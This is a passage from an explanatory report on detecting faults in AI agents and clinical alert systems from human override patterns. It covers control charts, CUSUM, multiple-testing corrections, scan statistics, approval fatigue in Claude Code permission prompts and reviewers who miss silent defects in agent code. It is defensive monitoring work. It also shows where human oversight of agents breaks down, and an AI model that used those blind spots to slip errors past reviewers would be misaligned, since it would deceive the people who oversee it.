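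The method fails where people don't write comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those entries were meaningless, such as a single repeated letter.

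#### Alerts that fire too often or too rarely

Other researchers have looked for faults by tracking how often a rule fires. This method involves no human judgement, so it offers a comparison for overrides rather than evidence about them. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, applied six statistical models to four alerts with known faults. Five of the models found the anomalies in an alert about lead tests for children and in one about a pneumococcal vaccine. The sixth found the anomalies in an alert about thyroid tests. Because every alert in the study was faulty, the results can't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

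*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) provides that figure for another hospital system. The researchers examined 226 rules over five years. Experts inspected graphs, and the researchers also used control charts, which flag a count that leaves its normal range. Of 21 suspicious changes, four proved to be malfunctions. One occurred because somebody accidentally added and removed a medication code, and another because nobody switched on a seasonal alert. The control charts were usable for about two thirds of the rules. They had a sensitivity of 95%, but only 29% of their flags were correct.

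| Method | Cases examined or flagged | Proved faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reading override comments | 120 rules with at least ten comments | 75 |
| Most comments per alert | Top 20 rules | 8 |
| Most frustrated comments | Top 20 rules | 16 |
| Text classifier | Top 20 rules | 17 |
| Changes in firing rate | 21 anomalies | 4 (8 false alarms, 9 unclear) |

The comment results can't be compared directly with the firing results, because most of the rules in Boston were faulty from the start. The two methods also find different faults. A rule that has handled carvedilol incorrectly since its first day fires at a steady rate, so a chart of its firings stays flat while complaints accumulate. Nobody can override a seasonal alert that never fires, so that fault shows up only as missing firings.

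#### A spike without a software error

A more recent project at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, used overrides as the first screen for malfunctioning alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, tracked about 1,500 alerts over the first half of 2023. Eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these were stable and three had risen sharply.

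The team investigated one of the three in depth, an alert that a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. But the hospitals had just ended universal masking, and many nurses at that site were new and considered the matter infection control's job. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators.

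The cluster did reveal a real problem, a poor fit between the alert and its surroundings. The override rate, meaning the proportion of alerts that staff rejected, would not have revealed it, because it averaged 95.3% for the three alerts whose override counts rose and 95.0% for the eight whose counts were stable. The study is also a poor test of whether overrides generally track faults. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe the most-overridden alerts as the most malfunctioning ones, although the expert panel traced several of them to regulatory requirements.

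### When the override is the mistake

Some clusters of overrides occur where people reject good advice. Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. In a study of kidney-dose alerts, clinicians overrode 78.2% of the alerts, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of the overrides appropriate. If the judged cases were typical, reviewers would consider about 55 of every 100 alerts wrongly overridden. A hospital that treated these overrides as proof of a bad rule might have switched off a useful warning.

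People have particular trouble with forecasts. According to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, people who receive a statistical prediction may decide better than before but still do worse than the prediction alone. Some knowingly give up accuracy to keep some control, and some prefer their own judgement even when clear evidence shows that the algorithm is better. People also rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat an error, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Staff might therefore keep overriding an agent for some time after its developers have repaired it.

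Overrides can also reflect the reviewer's prejudices. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Overrides could therefore cluster by race because of the judges, even if the scores contained no new error. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screening rates for the highest-risk cases rose for both Black and white children after the tool launched, slightly more for white children.

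Reviewers may also catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite another study, from Maryland, where clerical mistakes sometimes produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. A single catch rate would hide such differences, so a team that seeds its queue with errors should include errors in both directions.

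To find out which overrides were right, a team needs evidence from outside the review. In Allegheny County, that evidence came from the social workers' visits. Singh and colleagues propose storing each override with the patient's later outcome, such as blood pressure after 30 days. This works only if someone also tracks outcomes when the clinician accepted the recommendation. A refund desk could check a sample of both accepted and overridden drafts against delivery records.

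### What reviewers need to catch errors

Independent information probably contributed most to the result in Allegheny County. If the workers had seen only the score, they could not have told a false 12 from a true one. More detail from the software isn't necessarily a substitute. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led workers to trust the display and stop opening the original records. A reviewer who judges an agent's draft from the agent's own summary of the order history runs a similar risk, because if the agent has misread the history, the summary will probably contain the same mistake.

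The answer must also be knowable at the time of review. A clinician can look up whether a patient already takes carvedilol, but nobody can look up whether a child will come to harm next year. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on people who follow software too readily mostly concerns diagnosis, while research on people who distrust it mostly concerns prediction. Overrides of an agent's factual claims are therefore probably better evidence than overrides of its forecasts.

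Reviewers need expertise to recognise a system's errors. The Allegheny workers had practised without the score before it was launched, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired afterwards would do as well. Capability overrides can outnumber acceptances, as in Singh and colleagues' hypothetical example of 35 out of 50 primary care doctors rejecting a correct recommendation.

Reviewers also need time, which is easier to provide or take away. The call workers had enough time to open the records, but studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on the software. If an organisation raises its reviewers' quota, it may therefore lower the share of errors they catch, even if the agent stays the same.

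Reviewers also need the authority to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Allegheny County's rule that some overrides needed a supervisor's approval was a milder obstacle. Workers still dropped a third of the mandatory cases, and they clearly corrected overestimates only in the highest score range, where many cases needed approval. But when a supervisor refuses a request, the final decision looks as if the worker agreed with the system, so where overrides need approval, the log should include requests as well as final decisions.

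## How can a real cluster be told from chance?

Override counts rise and fall even when nothing has changed, so a team needs to know how large a rise deserves attention. Suppose a retailer's agent handles 20 types of task. Staff review 500 actions of each type every week and normally override 5% of them. One week, the override rate for damaged parcels rises to 9%, while the rate for the other 19 types stays at 5%.

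| | Expected overrides | Observed overrides | Standard deviation | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 task types | 500 | 520 | 21.8 | 0.9 |
| Damaged parcels | 25 | 45 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The standard deviation measures how much a count typically varies by chance. If each of *n* actions has the same independent probability *p* of an override, the standard deviation of the number of overrides is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For damaged parcels, this is √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.9.

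Even with nothing wrong, the retailer's total would rise by 20 or more in almost one week in five. A count of 45 or more for damaged parcels would occur by chance about once in 7,700 weeks. Both rows include the same 20 extra overrides, but in the total they are harder to distinguish from the random variation of the 19 unaffected task types.

### Setting the baseline

The retailer counts only reviewed actions, so it has to either keep the same rule for choosing which actions to review or compare only actions chosen under the same rule.

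Each task type needs its own baseline for each version of the agent. A version has to include the prompt, tools and settings as well as the model, because the model's name did not change when the faults in Claude Code occurred.

Even a single task type can contain easy and hard cases. Suppose the 500 damaged-parcel actions normally consist of 300 domestic orders, with a 3% override rate, and 200 foreign orders, with an 8% rate. The expected count is 9 + 16 = 25 overrides. If the next week has 200 domestic and 300 foreign orders, the expected count is 6 + 24 = 30, and the overall rate rises from 5% to 6% although the rate for each group is unchanged. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they monitor surgeons. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, a study of cardiac surgery data, warns that a standard chart may react to a change in the mix of patients instead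 of a change in performance. The usual remedy is to give every patient an expected risk. Similarly, the retailer can calculate its expected count by adding up the expected override rates of the actions its staff reviewed.

A baseline is itself an estimate. If the retailer has eight earlier weeks of data on damaged parcels, accounting for the baseline's uncertainty reduces the rise from 4.1 to 3.9 standard deviations. With only one earlier week, it reduces the rise to 2.9. This is a problem after every release, because the new version has little history.

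*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its underlying model changes and building a new baseline before it resumes. The paper's monitor compares the agent's written reasoning with earlier examples, and a new model may phrase its reasoning so differently that the old examples are useless. Override rates, however, stay comparable across versions, so a team should compare a new version with the old baseline before building a new one. Otherwise, the new baseline will treat any harm the release did as normal.

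### Control limits

A p-chart is a control chart for proportions that flags a rate outside its normal range. SAS's software manual *PCHART Statement* gives the default limits as three standard errors above and below the central line, which is why engineers call them three-sigma limits.

For damaged parcels, the limits are 2.1% and 7.9%, so a week with 40 or more overrides triggers an alarm. If the true rate has risen to 9%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is about 80%. If the rate has not changed, the count reaches 40 about once in 370 weeks.

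The lower limit is also useful because, by the override-rate identity, a count of 10 or fewer could mean either that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped catching its errors.

Three-sigma limits work badly for small slices. A slice with 20 reviewed actions and one expected override a week has an upper limit of 3.9, so four overrides trigger an alarm. Chance alone produces four or more overrides about once in 63 weeks. Teams with small slices should calculate the binomial probability directly or combine several weeks.

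### Detecting a slow rise

Suppose the rate for damaged parcels rises only from 5% to 6%. The expected weekly count is then 30, still far below the limit of 40. Each week has a 4.1% chance of exceeding the limit, so the average wait for an alarm is about 24 weeks. The p-chart is slow because it tests each week separately, so even 15 slightly high weeks in a row don't trigger an alarm if each is below the limit.

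A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, sets out how to design one. If *X* is this week's count, the running total is:

new total = max(0, old total + *X* − *k*)

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*. The reference value *k* lies about halfway between the normal count and the raised count that the team wants to detect. For a rise from 25 to 30, Bourazas's formula for binomial counts gives *k* = 27.4. In a normal week the count is usually below 27.4, so the total tends to fall, though never below zero. After the rise, the total grows by an average of 2.6 a week.

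The limit *h* determines how often false alarms occur. For one false alarm in 1,000 weeks, Bourazas's table gives an *h* of 5.07 standard deviations, which is 24.7 overrides here. The invented counts below show how such a chart works.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 29 | 33 | 27 | 31 | 34 | 26 | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| Running total | 1.6 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 28.4 |

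The alarm comes in week 9, although no single week came close to 40 overrides. The team can also use the chart to estimate when the change began, which is the week after the total was last at zero. Here that is week 1, so the team can look up what it released then.

To find the average delay, Bourazas uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. With *k* and *h* in standard deviations, the average time between false alarms is:

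(e^(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1) / (2*k*²), where *b* = *h* + 1.166

The same formula gives the delay after a rise of *d* standard deviations if *k* − *d* replaces *k*. The rise from 25 to 30 is 1.03 standard deviations, so *k* − *d* is 0.5 − 1.03 = −0.53, and the delay is 10 weeks.

| Chart for one task type | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a rise from 5% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Upper three-sigma limit | 370 weeks | 24 weeks |
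| CUSUM, *h* = 20.0 | 370 weeks | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, *h* = 24.7 | 1,000 weeks | 10 weeks |

The CUSUM figures are based on the assumption that weekly counts are normally distributed. Real override counts are somewhat skewed towards high values, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows, but the difference in delay is far too large for this skew to explain.

The three-sigma limit detects large jumps faster than the CUSUM does. If the rate rises to 9%, the three-sigma limit takes 1.2 weeks on average to detect the change, while the CUSUM takes about two. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both charts together.

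The retailer could also update its CUSUM after each action, as hospitals do after each operation, instead of waiting until the end of the week for an alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the weights for yes-or-no outcomes. To detect a rise in the override rate from 5% to 6%, each override adds 0.182 to the total and each acceptance subtracts 0.0106, so one override outweighs 17 acceptances.

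The main weakness is that the team has to decide in advance what size of rise to look for. A chart built for a rise to 6% has the shortest possible delay in detecting that rise, but not in detecting others. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on charts for patient survival, that a wrong guess can also cause false alerts.

### Watching 20 task types at once

The retailer has 20 charts, one for each task type. If it tests each one weekly at the conventional 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team would investigate something in most weeks even if the agent never changed.

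In an ordinary week, the highest of the 20 counts will be around 34, a rate of almost 7%. Sorting the task types by override rate will therefore nearly always put something that looks like a problem at the top.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each task type at 0.25% keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5% and raises the alarm threshold from 34 overrides to 41. Damaged parcels, with 45, still exceeds it. The correction also makes the test somewhat less sensitive. A task type whose true override rate has risen to 9% reaches 34 overrides in 97% of weeks but 41 in only 76%.

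The risk of mistaking chance for a real cluster grows with the number of slices. A team that splits its data by software version, country and customer group can easily have 1,000 slices. A result with a probability of 0.00013 is convincing when it appears in one of 20 slices, but the probability that at least one of 1,000 slices would produce such a result by chance is about 12%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The team sorts the 20 probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on, and flags everything up to the last one that passes. Suppose that in the week damaged parcels had 45 overrides, a second task type had 40. Its probability of 0.0027 is just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025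 but below the second-place threshold of 0.005, so only Benjamini–Hochberg flags it. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team that has time to investigate an occasional false lead, but Bonferroni is safer if an alarm shuts the agent down.

These corrections account only for the slices tested in one week. False alarms also accumulate over time. Together, 20 upper three-sigma limits produce a false alarm about every 19 weeks, and 20 CUSUMs, each set to average 1,000 weeks between false alarms, produce one about every 50 weeks.

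### Scanning for clusters that nobody listed

A single fault can affect several of the retailer's task types. A broken address lookup might raise overrides from 25 to 34 in each of four types. Each count is only 1.8 standard deviations above its baseline, too little to trigger an alarm after correction for multiple comparisons. Together, the four types have 136 overrides where the retailer expected 100, a rise of 3.6 standard deviations.

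A scan statistic searches for such combinations. It calculates a score for every slice, including groups of task types, and reports the slice with the highest score. Epidemiologists use it to find clusters of disease on a map, and *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) traces one widely used form to a 1997 paper by Kulldorff. Maurya, Dyer and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Scan*, give a version for counts with a known baseline. If a slice has *C* observed and *B* expected overrides, and *C* is larger than *B*, its score is:

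*C*·ln(*C*/*B*) + *B* − *C*

If *C* is not larger than *B*, the score is zero. For damaged parcels, the score is 45 × ln(45/25) + 25 − 45 = 6.45. For the four types affected by the address lookup, it is 136 × ln(136/100) + 100 − 136 = 5.82.

The score is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. A score of 6.45 means the observed count is about 630 times as likely at a rate of 9% as at 5%. This ratio exaggerates the evidence because the formula uses whichever rate best fits the count, rather than one set in advance.

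Taking the square root of twice the score roughly converts it to standard deviations, because the result behaves approximately like a normal variable, according to *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021). For damaged parcels that gives 3.6, less than the 4.1 in the first table. The lower figure is more accurate here, since the exact binomial probability corresponds to about 3.65. The 4.1 is too high because high override counts are more common than a normal curve predicts.

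#### Why the search needs its own simulation

A search over combinations of features covers far more subgroups than any list. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) point out that four features with five values each already define about a million subgroups. To avoid checking them all, their method takes one feature at a time and sorts its values by how strongly they deviate from expectation. The best-scoring group for that feature always consists of the top few values in that order, so 20 task types require 20 checks instead of about a million. The method then moves to the next feature and repeats the cycle until the score stops rising. It is fast, but it can miss the best group when there are several features.

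With so many candidates, some slice will always have a high score. The team therefore has to find out how high the best score usually gets when nothing is wrong:

1. Simulate a week in which every reviewed action has its baseline chance of an override.
2. Run the same search on the simulated week and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this, for example 999 times.
4. Rank the real week's highest score among the simulated ones.

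*Anomaly Detection in Spatio-Temporal Data* (2023) gives the p-value as *R*/(*M* + 1), where *M* is the number of simulations and *R* is the rank of the real score. If the retailer searches only the 20 single task types, two or three of the 999 simulated weeks should reach the real score of 6.45. The real week would rank third or fourth, giving a p-value of 0.003 or 0.004. If the search also covers every combination of task types, the simulated scores will be higher, and 6.45 may no longer be unusually high.

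*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) similarly compares the top subgroup's score with the highest scores expected if there were no effect.

#### What such a search finds

Zhang and Neill applied their method to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its risk scores were too low for defendants with more than five earlier offences. Of these defendants, 72% reoffended, against a predicted 60%. After correcting for this, they found two more groups. Men under 25 reoffended more often than predicted (60% against 50%). Women charged with misdemeanours reoffended less often than predicted (21% against 38%), but only if their risk score was 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10.

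The finding about women shows both the value and the danger of a search. Few analysts would have thought to check this group, and the result passed the significance test with a p-value of 0.035. But there is no obvious reason why a fault should affect scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5. The group's definition would have been even more complicated if Zhang and Neill had not subtracted a penalty for complexity.

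An effect found by searching also usually looks larger than it is, because the slice that stands out most tends to be one where chance added to a real difference. Zhang and Neill searched one half of several datasets and checked the groups they found against the other half. The groups deviated in the same direction there, but by less.

Fresh data is therefore the easiest check on a cluster. If the damaged-parcels slice stands out this week, the team can test it alone on next week's data. The team does not need to correct for 20 tests this time, because it chose the slice before seeing the new data. A threshold of 34 overrides is enough, and if the true override rate is 9%, the count would reach that threshold 97% of the time.

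### Overrides that come in batches

The calculations so far treat every override as separate evidence. They assume that every item in a sample has the same probability of failing, a condition stated in SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts*. Human reviewers break this condition because some are stricter than others.

Suppose the retailer draws ten reviewers each week from a large pool, and each checks 50 of the damaged-parcel actions. Four fifths of the pool override 2.5% of the actions they see, and the rest, who are stricter, override 15%, so the average is still 5%. In a typical week two of the ten are strict, and the expected number of overrides is 25. In about 3% of weeks five happen to be strict, and the expected number rises to about 44 even though the agent has not changed.

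A within-reviewer correlation expresses how much more alike two decisions by the same person are than two decisions by different people. In this pool it is about 0.05. If each reviewer handles *m* actions and the correlation is *r*, the variance of the total count grows by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1)·*r* = 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45

The standard deviation grows by a factor of the square root of 3.45, from 4.9 to 9.1 overrides. The rise of 20 overrides is now 2.2 standard deviations instead of 4.1, and the upper three-sigma limit moves from 40 overrides to just over 52. If each task type has its own reviewers, at least one of the 20 task types would show a rise this large by chance in about a quarter of weeks.

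A correlation that looks small can thus remove most of the evidence. The 0.05 is invented, and each team has to estimate its own correlation from past reviews. The factor applies only if the reviewers change from week to week or vary in strictness over time. If the same ten people review damaged parcels every week and keep their habits, the baseline already includes their differences.

A team can reduce the problem by having more people review each task type. If 100 reviewers check five actions each, the factor falls to 1.2, and the same rise equals 3.7 standard deviations. The team can also calculate the expected count from the usual override rates of the reviewers on duty, so that 45 overrides would look ordinary in a week with five strict reviewers.

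In a scan, the simulation has to preserve the batches. The team can sample reviewers from past weeks and keep all of each reviewer's decisions together, rather than sampling each action separately. The same applies to other sources of batches, such as one large customer whose complaints all concern the same shipment.

Consecutive weeks can be correlated too, for example if a difficult batch of orders takes a fortnight to clear. Bourazas describes a CUSUM that should produce a false alarm once every 200 periods, but produces one every 38 periods if the correlation between one period and the next is 0.5. The standard remedy is to model the normal pattern over time and chart only the deviations from it.

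A badly matched simulation can cause even larger errors. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor that compares the average of 500 approved runs of an agent with the average of its latest 100. A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved runs in half and see how far the halves differ. But an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250, so this threshold was too tight. The monitor flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier, instead of the intended 5%. Simulating the comparison with the true sample sizes fixed the problem. The test used artificial data for 17 agents, and Narayanan and Nagaraj concede that their correction still assumes that production runs are independent.

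### Adding a few careful checks

Once a team accounts for some reviewers being stricter than others, a cluster of ordinary overrides may be too weak to show whether the agent has a real problem. Expert checks are better evidence of whether an action was wrong, but they are expensive, so several recent methods are designed to get more information from a small number of them.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from another model. Suppose that model checks 1,500 actions by the retailer's agent and marks 8% as wrong. Experts check 100 other actions and find that 6% are wrong, while the model marks 9% of the same 100 as wrong. The model therefore overestimates the error rate by about 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the agent is 5%. In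 its basic form, this estimate is right on average however poor the model is, though a poor model makes it noisier. The method uses past data to set how much weight to give the model's labels.

An alarm sounds when the average error rate since launch is demonstrably above the starting rate plus a tolerance. A team can check the result after every action and still keep the chance of ever getting a false alarm below a limit it has chosen. Weekly tests at a fixed significance level do not provide this guarantee.

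In one experiment, the method monitored a small language model answering multiple-choice questions. At each step, the method received one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The alarm came earlier with better labelling models, on average at step 509 with the weakest one tested and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

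Cheap labels helped modestly, and both monitors were slow, partly because they average over the whole time since launch. If the retailer's agent has an error rate of 5% for 40 weeks and then 9%, the average takes more than 13 weeks to reach 6%. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to detect lasting deterioration and point to other methods for sudden faults. The retailer could use its overrides as the cheap labels and expert checks as the true ones, but the experts would have to check a random sample of all actions, because checking only overridden ones would make the correction wrong.

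If errors are very rare, a random sample contains hardly any, so it's more efficient to check suspicious cases more often and then weight the errors found to correct for the uneven checking. A retailer that checks half of its doubtful actions and a twentieth of the rest would count each error in the doubtful group as two and each error in the other group as 20. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, combining such weights with sorting cases into separate groups gives more accurate estimates than either technique alone. The advantage shrinks if the guess about which cases are suspicious is badly wrong.

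Other methods use no labels after deployment. Tan (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, adapts control charts to work without them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor based on disagreement between models, whose detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free methods need assumptions that are hard to verify. In their image test, the label-free monitor missed a deterioration that the other two detected. If an agent's mistakes look as fluent as its correct work, at least a few labels from people who check the facts seem necessary.

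### Grouping the written reasons

Reviewers' comments can make a cluster easier to tell from chance. Suppose that in 18 of the 45 overrides for damaged parcels, reviewers complain that the agent misread a photograph, when the usual number of such complaints is three a week. The score for that complaint is 18 × ln(18/3) + 3 − 18 = 17.3, far above the 6.45 for the task type as a whole. The comments also help the team see where to look. At the Boston hospitals, the tone of the comments was a much better guide to broken rules than the number of comments.

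Maurya and colleagues automated this kind of search before modern language models existed, using notes on why patients had come to emergency departments. Their software learns the usual topics from old notes, then searches notes from the last three days for new topics that the old ones don't cover. It assigns each note to a topic and scans for places with unusually many notes on a new topic. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that some new topics may be noise and rely on the scan to separate them from real events.

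A language model can group the comments with less preparation, and it can recognise that "wrong picture" and "that's not our parcel" may be the same complaint. In Netflix's test of a related skill, described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether two written reasons for rejecting a text agreed. On 300 pairs, its answers matched trained raters' answers 98.6% of the time. They caution that this is a much narrower task than judging the texts themselves. Sorting hundreds of comments without predefined themes is also harder than comparing two reasons.

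A particular danger is that the model will invent a theme. If it has to name five themes, it will usually name five, even if the comments have little in common. It may merge three unrelated complaints under a plausible label, or assign doubtful comments to a theme because the label is broad. A theme derived from this week's comments also has no baseline. If the model reads the 45 comments, creates the theme "photo problems" and then counts how many of the same 45 belong to it, the count is bound to look high.

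The retailer can avoid this circularity by having the model draw up the themes from old comments, with a "none" option for comments that fit no theme. The model then sorts old and new comments by the same list without seeing their dates, and people check a sample of its decisions. New kinds of complaint will collect under "none", and somebody has to read them. If the model proposes a new theme for them, the team can test it on the following week's comments, as with any other cluster found by searching.

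Reading individual cases is worthwhile even when the metrics look normal. At Netflix, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts a week, and an alarm sounds if the automated judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. No alarm sounded during a five-week test, but the raters repeatedly found weaknesses concentrated in particular genres, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultures.

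A team can also measure how often its model reports new themes when there are none. The team takes comments from several weeks in which nothing changed, shuffles them into artificial weeks and asks the model what is new in each. If the model reports an emerging problem in 12 of 20 shuffled weeks, a similar report about the real week is very weak evidence of a problem.

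## Has the agent changed, or have the reviewers or the work?

A cluster of overrides that passes every statistical test may mean that the agent is making more mistakes, that the reviewers are judging the same output differently, or that they are reviewing different cases than before. These changes can also offset one another, so a steady override rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

### How a steady rate can hide drift

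Suppose an agent writes refund drafts for a retailer, and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers override 60% of the wrong drafts and 2% of the acceptable ones, which gives an override rate of 4.9%. An update then doubles the agent's error rate to 10%, but over the same months the share of wrong drafts that reviewers override falls to 31%, so the override rate stays at 4.9%.

| Per 1,000 reviewed drafts | Before | After |
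|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 30 | 31 |
| Acceptable drafts overridden | 19 | 18 |
| All overrides | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 20 | 69 |

The change is visible here only among the drafts that reviewers accepted, of which 2.1% were wrong before it and 7.3% were wrong after. No control chart of the override rate would raise an alarm. Checking whether the overrides were correct wouldn't reveal the change either, because about three in five are correct both before and after it.

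### How closely people check an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users change how they supervise it as they gain experience. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

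Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent rather than a loss of interest. A newcomer who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when something goes wrong. Even if the agent stayed the same, a team that logged only rejected permission requests would probably see fewer overrides as its users gained experience, while a team that logged only interruptions would see more.

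Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they changed their requirements.

#### Approval fatigue

People who approve one request after another tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic suspects that many people approve the prompts by reflex. These rates alone can't show this, since most commands are routine and a plan contains far more to object to than a single command.

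An experiment in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

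The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers blocked. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

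With a catch rate this low, rejected prompts contain almost no information about danger. Suppose real users also catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and reject 3% of harmless ones. If dangerous commands then rose from 1 to 10 in every 1,000, the rejection rate would increase by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier can achieve a high catch rate by blocking too much.

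Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

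Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has an interest in this conclusion. It published the figures in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on most subscriptions from 14 August, and it advertises that business customers who use the mode submit about 25% more code changes.

#### Careful-looking checks

Some people examine an agent's work and still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and the error was identified in a comment. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

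Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 cases, but their extra checks often couldn't have revealed the defect. In 23 cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

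In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

Participants didn't notice that their checking had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A drop in review time may therefore be a better warning than a drop in reviewers' confidence, although part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects they found.

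Reviewers' skill also affected the catch rate. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So a retailer's catch rate could fall if it replaces experienced reviewers with new ones, even if the new staff have used agents for years.

An obvious failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, an agent that stops making obvious mistakes will make its reviewers worse at catching hidden ones. An update that removed visible errors and added silent ones could both lower the catch rate and raise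 the number of undetected errors.

#### Fatigue that raises the override rate

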